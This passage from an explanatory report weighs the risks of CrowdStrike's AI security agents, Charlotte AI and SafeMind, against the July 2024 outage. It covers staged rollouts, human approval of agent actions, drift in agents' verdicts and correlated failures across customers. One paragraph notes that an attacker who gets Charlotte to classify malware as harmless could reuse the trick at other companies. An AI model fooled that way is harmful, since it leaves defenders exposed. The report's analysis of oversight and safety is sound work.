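The checks were automated. Software rejected rules with invalid syntax or made-up fields, and rules that would work only for a particular computer or user. It then ran each remaining rule against the recorded attack and sent back any that found nothing. A separate AI reviewer then assessed whether the rule looked for the attacker's behaviour robustly.

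In its announcement, NVIDIA (2026) wrote that the defending system "generates detection candidates, validates them and promotes them". This describes the test in the simulated network, where "promotes" meant sending rules to the detection engine there. It does not describe SafeMind putting new rules on customers' machines.

CrowdStrike's first commercial use of SafeMind was narrower. The attacking model, Red Tempest, reviews customers' code for weaknesses as part of a consulting service. CrowdStrike described the defending model, Blue Solano, as a component of future products. The company later announced a SafeMind product that imitates attackers on the Falcon platform.

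None of these accounts shows SafeMind sending its own rules to customers or specifies what would have to happen first. NVIDIA recommends that security experts control how the validated output is used, but that is a design principle, not a description of CrowdStrike's release process. It is unclear whether a person has to approve each rule, which matters because CrowdStrike's automated validator passed the rule that crashed Windows in 2024. Unlike that rule, the rules in NVIDIA's test were queries that search recorded events, so a bad one would be more likely to miss an attack or raise false alarms than to crash a computer.

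The performance figures for SafeMind come from several different tests.

| Result | What it compares | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 41.9% against 16.5% | Share of generated rules that caught the recorded attack, with the tuned system and with a standard setup | NVIDIA's test with CrowdStrike |
| 45% against 29% | Share of rules passing that check that also caught at least one of eight new attacks, for the tuned system (5 of 11) and a rival frontier system (10 of 35) | The same test |
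| 13% more accurate and 97% cheaper | Blue Solano and the leading proprietary model tested | CrowdStrike's internal evaluations, reported by NVIDIA |
| 29% higher detection rate, remediation six times faster, 99% cheaper | SafeMind and unnamed frontier and open-source models | CrowdStrike's launch announcement, which gives no method |

The number 29 is SafeMind's advantage in the launch announcement and, by coincidence, the rival system's score in NVIDIA's test.

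NVIDIA's test is the most informative because the post explains how it worked. Three of SafeMind's rules caught attacks, did not flag harmless traffic and passed a final review, and together they covered all eight attacks. None of the rival system's rules met all three conditions. However, the attacks all belonged to one family, and the test included too little harmless traffic to show how many false alarms the rules would raise in a real company. NVIDIA said the results were "not a general benchmark".

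### What analysts expect, and who is using it

Forrester had doubts about the agents' autonomy in September 2025 but still advised security teams to start using them. Fernando Montenegro of the research firm Futurum Group took a similar view a few weeks later. He called the agentic SOC "a desirable destination" but expected a "likely bumpy" road with some changes of course. He thought agents built by security companies were a good place to start, because those companies can limit the language model's unpredictability.

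Gartner has been more categorical, titling one report *Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC*. Riedel Networks' download page for *Predict 2025* quotes a passage saying that "humans will always contribute critical skills". Gartner's *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025) calls full autonomy impossible because people have to oversee the systems and new threats keep emerging. It recommends automating individual tasks rather than the whole process.

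Gartner's "never" is a strong claim about a technology that is improving this quickly, and Gartner supports it with arguments rather than measurements. The prediction is also compatible with much of what CrowdStrike wants to build, because a SOC could hand most triage and containment to agents and still need people to set limits and handle unfamiliar attacks. Similarly, Underhill reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, expects security operations to become much more autonomous within five years, with people still involved in the most important decisions.

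There is less evidence about how many customers use Charlotte, and for what. Jaiswal (2025), in *Charlotte AI Usage Jumps 85%*, reported that usage grew by 85 percent in one quarter of 2025, but did not state the starting level, so the number of customers could be large or small. theCUBE Research named adoption as a caveat that year because most CrowdStrike customers had not moved to the flexible licence that gives access to all the company's products. Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Deepens Agentic SOC Strategy Across Partners, Services, and Devices* (2026) still considered the strategy dependent on customers adopting more of those products and on how quickly large organisations deploy them.

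Some large companies use Charlotte AI. On CrowdStrike's September 2026 product page, a manager at the food company Mondelez said Charlotte helped analysts understand events quickly, and one at American Express said AgentWorks had sped up "select use cases". A manager at the software company Pegasystems praised the controls. None mentioned letting Charlotte contain a computer without approval.

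## What lesson did critics draw from the outage, and does the comparison hold?

Most critics drew lessons from the July 2024 outage about software updates and reliance on a single supplier. Only a handful of named writers have connected it with AI agents. Peter Bassill and Errin O'Connor made that connection their main argument, and each has a company that sells a remedy. The Forrester and Gartner analysts who doubted that security could soon be autonomous had other reasons, so their doubts do not support the comparison.

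### Lessons about updates and suppliers

Constellation Research's *From Blue Screen to Blackout* appeared within days of the outage, before CrowdStrike had explained the cause. It recommended gradual rollouts, "canary zones" (small groups of machines that receive a change first) and very fast rollback. It also warned that the same failure could have hit any security company whose software has deep access to customers' machines, in a market that a few large vendors dominate.

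A year later, *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave much the same advice. The alliance also faulted customers for not testing the change, which is harsh because they had no way to delay new rules. More usefully, it advised them to plan how staff would physically reach crashed machines and to cover supplier failures in contracts.

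Members of Congress also worried about dependence. Representative Bennie Thompson was concerned that one supplier's error could do such widespread damage. In a written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, he called for more variety among suppliers. Green was concerned that China might cause similar disruption on purpose. He quoted Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who had called the outage "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do to us", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2024).

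Huang (2024) mentioned AI in passing in *A Cybersecurity Expert's Perspective on the CrowdStrike Incident*, listing AI models among the things organisations should test in isolation, update gradually and be ready to roll back. Huang also advised organisations to use models from more than one source. The advice was about computer systems in general and did not single out AI agents.

### Bassill's argument

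Peter Bassill, whose company sells a rival AI security product called EmilyAI, wrote in a blog post later in 2024 that the outage "was not an AI incident". But he argued that AI security agents carry the same kind of risk "with sharper edges".

Bassill argued that a company relying on one supplier's automatically updated kernel software has handed over "effective remote-command authority" for its computers. CrowdStrike meant no harm on 19 July, but the effect was the same as if an attacker had taken over its update system. Suppliers of AI agents also update their models centrally, so an agent may behave differently in the afternoon than it did in the morning, and the customer has no good way to inspect the change. Bassill concluded that a bad AI update could affect at least as many machines as a bad content update, and gave three reasons why it would be worse.

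The first is that AI agents make decisions. A conventional tool looks for known patterns, so a bad update stops it from finding them. An agent judges what an event means, and a bad update can change its judgment while everything still appears to work. Bassill overstated the contrast, since the Falcon sensor already decides on its own to block some programs. But he was right that a change in judgment is harder to notice. The outage was obvious because 8.5 million computers crashed, but a customer might not learn for weeks that an agent had started to dismiss a certain kind of attack.

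Bassill's second reason is that the agents' reasoning is opaque. An engineer can usually work out within minutes why a fixed rule is raising false alarms, he wrote, but with a language model the same job takes hours or days and may never produce a full explanation. These times are a practitioner's estimates, not measurements. Still, CrowdStrike traced the July crash to one missing value, and probably no one could explain an agent's changed verdict so precisely.

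The third is that customers often cannot go back to an earlier version. In 2024, a company using a language model on a supplier's servers usually had no way to do so. Bassill contrasted this with content updates, where a supplier can at least release changes in stages and let customers stay on a version that works. CrowdStrike offered neither option for new rules until after the outage, so the difference was smaller in practice than he suggested.

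This third reason is also weaker now, at least for Charlotte AI, because its customers can return an agent to an earlier version. That may not be enough if the underlying language model has changed. An old model also doesn't help when the alerts have changed. In the CrowdStrike research by Khanna and colleagues, the model stayed the same from one test period to the next, but its decisions to close alerts became much less reliable.

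Bassill's remedies are more specific than most. EmilyAI runs a new model alongside the current one on the same live alerts, without acting on the new model's verdicts, so that engineers can compare the two before switching. It stores several hours of alerts, and any earlier model can re-evaluate them. It links each verdict to the model that produced it. The system runs on the customer's hardware, so a failure at Bassill's company should not spread to customers.

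Bassill advised buyers to ask suppliers whether they can pin a model version, how the supplier stages its updates, what the records show about each verdict, and what happens if a bad model reaches everyone at once. These are good questions, though by his account EmilyAI does well on all of them, so the list also promotes it. He also acknowledged that running the system in-house puts more work on the customer, and called both arrangements defensible.

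### O'Connor and the agents that businesses build

O'Connor, who founded a consultancy that sells AI governance, made a broader version of the argument in EPC Group's *Lawn Darts, CrowdStrike, and the AI Agent Blast Radius* (2026). O'Connor used lawn darts, a garden game with heavy, pointed darts, as an example of a product whose design made injuries inevitable, and saw the July 2024 outage and today's AI agents in the same way.

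O'Connor meant the agents that companies build with tools such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, not Charlotte AI. EPC Group scores their risk by multiplying how many agents a company runs, how much each can access, and how much each can do without permission. O'Connor did not want companies to slow down, because employees would then use agents in secret.

O'Connor wrote that every organisation now creates "their own potential outage" each time an employee saves a new agent. That danger is real but differs from the July 2024 outage, since an agent that one company has set up badly harms mainly that company. O'Connor's other example, a template or ready-made agent, is closer, because one flaw in it could affect thousands of companies if they all used it.

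### The opposite lesson

Some writers thought the outage showed that security software needed more intelligence. *Automation Resilience*, an essay published soon afterwards by the industry analysis firm Intellyx, blamed the automation that delivered the update. The updater checked that it had installed the file correctly, but not whether the computer still worked, and it could not undo the change. Intellyx called this kind of updater "dumb" and suggested that AI agents might do better.

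The essay also explained why this would be difficult. A check on the affected computer might never have run, because Windows had already crashed, so a program on another machine would have had to detect the problem and reverse it. That program would also have to handle faults nobody had imagined.

However, Intellyx also warned that if agents repaired all the simple failures, people would come to rely on them and be less prepared for the failures that agents could not repair. It therefore called such agents "potentially even more dangerous" than the simple updater. Its final advice was to plan for recovery from any failure, including a failure of the AI.

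An ordinary program could have caught the July fault without an intelligent agent if CrowdStrike had updated only a few machines first. Sensors regularly contact CrowdStrike's servers, and a crashed computer stops doing so, so the program could have halted the release when the first machines lost contact. But CrowdStrike sent the rule to every online customer in the same session, which would have left even a very capable agent with little to protect.

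Gregory Richardson, an executive at BlackBerry's cybersecurity business, made a different case for AI in *Key learnings from the days the digital world stood still*. He argued that a lightweight AI model on each computer could avoid such outages because it would need fewer updates. Fewer updates mean fewer chances to break something, but a model that rarely changes may miss new kinds of attack.

In 2024, CrowdStrike was already releasing the sensor's AI models in stages, but it sent the hand-written rules to everyone at once. The AI models therefore had the safer release process, which suggests that the process matters more than whether a change involves AI.

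### Why failing together is worse

O'Connor's score leaves out whether agents are likely to fail at the same time. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. The average is 10 failures a year, whether the failures are independent or all come from a single fault that hits every customer. But independent failures would number about 10 in most years, while a shared fault would cause none in most years and 1,000 in about one year in 100.

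| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 99 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |

The standard deviation measures how widely the yearly totals spread around the average. If the failures are independent, most years have between 7 and 13 failures. If they share a cause, an average of 99 years in 100 have no failures, and everyone fails together in the other year.

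Real suppliers fall between these extremes, but a shared failure is much harder to recover from. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to another hospital and call in technicians, but neither may be available if every hospital in the city loses its computers on the same morning.

This also limits what a customer can learn from its own experience. An agent may make few mistakes at one company and still expose it to a rare failure that hits all the supplier's customers.

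### How close is the comparison?

When a Charlotte workflow wrongly isolates one laptop, the mistake affects one customer and perhaps one employee. A badly written workflow could isolate hundreds of machines, but they would all belong to the customer that set it up, whereas the July 2024 outage hit many customers at once.

The comparison is much closer when CrowdStrike changes a model that many customers use, since a fault in the new version could alter verdicts for all of them. Meyers described to Congress a staged rollout for rules sent to the sensor, but we can't infer from this whether CrowdStrike releases changes to Charlotte's models in the same way.

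Even without an update, a shared model can fail at every company that uses it. An attacker who finds a way to get Charlotte to classify a malicious program as harmless at one company can try the same method at the next. Customers could reduce this risk by using different models, as Huang advised, but they would then have to test each one.

A wrong verdict from Charlotte does not crash Windows, as a fault in the kernel can, but an agent with permission to isolate servers or lock accounts could still stop a company from working. CrowdStrike's *3 Principles to Safely Scale Agentic AI* advises companies to treat AI agents as privileged identities (accounts with unusually powerful access) and warns that every connection can increase the damage when something goes wrong. The advice concerns AI agents in general, so it also applies to CrowdStrike's.

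Mistaken containment is also easier to reverse than the July crash. An isolated computer is still running, and an administrator can normally reconnect it remotely, whereas many of the crashed machines needed someone to fix them in person. But if an agent dismisses a real alert and an intruder copies a company's customer records, going back to an earlier model will not undo the theft.

The closest parallel is the trust people place in automated checks and a good track record. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the validator had been in place for more than a decade when it passed the faulty rule, and that, to his knowledge, this kind of failure had never happened before. Such a record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a process that causes a disaster once a decade on average still has about a 37 percent chance of getting through any given decade without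 one, if the risk stays constant.

Charlotte's 98 percent agreement with human analysts is a similar kind of record. It is a good reason to expect sensible verdicts on familiar alerts, but a much weaker reason to expect them after the model or the attacks change.

Customers have more control over Charlotte than they had over CrowdStrike's rules in July 2024, because they decide which responses need approval. Bassill's argument leaves out this substantial difference. But deciding what an agent may do doesn't let customers decide when its model changes, so a customer could leave every setting alone and still get different behaviour after an update.

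### Would human approval have stopped the July update?

An approver probably would not have caught the fault. The approver would have seen a routine rule, one of 10 to 12 that day, with a clean result from a validator that had worked for years. Finding the fault would have required comparing the rule with the sensor's code and noticing that the code supplied one value too few. When Representative Carlos Gimenez asked whether someone had departed from the company's process, Meyers said that employees had followed the process and that the validator was at fault.

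With a staged rollout, CrowdStrike's own computers would have crashed first, and the company could have stopped the release without understanding the fault. Green said at the hearing that he thought this change alone would have prevented the outage. A test on a single Windows machine would very likely have caught the fault too, but staging also protects against faults that appear only on some customers' systems.

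Human approval is more useful for the decisions Charlotte makes about individual machines. An analyst may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a suspicious program belongs to a test the company is running that week, or that a certain computer controls equipment in an operating theatre. Approval works less well when the analyst sees only the agent's explanation or has hundreds of requests to get through.

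Customers can also apply the idea behind staging to an agent's actions. For example, a company could let an agent isolate up to five computers an hour and require a person to approve any more. The agent could still respond to most attacks immediately, and one bad judgment could not shut down the whole company.

Staging is less effective for changes to an AI model, because wrong verdicts are harder to notice than crashes. Suppose a new model misses an extra 1 percent of real attacks, and the first group of customers faces 20 real attacks a week. On average the model would miss one additional attack every five weeks, and those customers might not notice it. Bassill's method of running two models side by side would help, since engineers could review every alert on which the models disagreed, but they would still not find the mistakes that both models made.

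### The cost of waiting

The main reply to this caution is that delay helps attackers. BizTech's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) makes the usual argument that defenders must respond at machine speed. Meyers had made a similar point to Congress about customers who postpone new rules.

How quickly a customer responds to an attack is different from how quickly a supplier changes the software on every customer's computers. During an attack, a delay of minutes can matter a great deal. But an agent can isolate a machine within seconds even if the supplier took two weeks to roll out the model it runs on.

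Slower releases delay protection when a new attack is spreading, but a short delay can be enough to catch faults that crash machines. On 19 July, even an hour's wait after the first group received the update would probably have revealed the problem. Most customers would have gone without one new rule for that hour, a small loss compared with the damage the outage did.

CrowdStrike does not seem to have answered Bassill or O'Connor directly, but its representatives have addressed parts of their argument. At the 2024 hearing, Meyers said companies needed to be "very careful and thoughtful" in adopting AI. He also predicted that organisations would run their own local AI systems and that the world would not depend on "a handful of AIs". That arrangement would make a shared failure less likely. CrowdStrike lets customers choose the models for agents they build, but it supplies Charlotte, a single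 product, to many organisations.

In a 2026 announcement, CrowdStrike partly accepted the critics' concern. It said that many vendors promote fully autonomous defences, but that success also requires "governance guardrails" and expert oversight. It warned that some organisations have to choose between human work that is too slow and "automation that outpaces their ability to govern it".

CrowdStrike's solution was to sell those organisations its own managed service and advice. For a company without enough security staff, that may well be safer than running agents on its own. It also makes the customer more dependent on CrowdStrike, which is the problem Thompson and Bassill raised. That dependence could soon grow, since CrowdStrike plans to buy the cloud security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in stock, according to AP's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler in a $44 billion deal* (2026).
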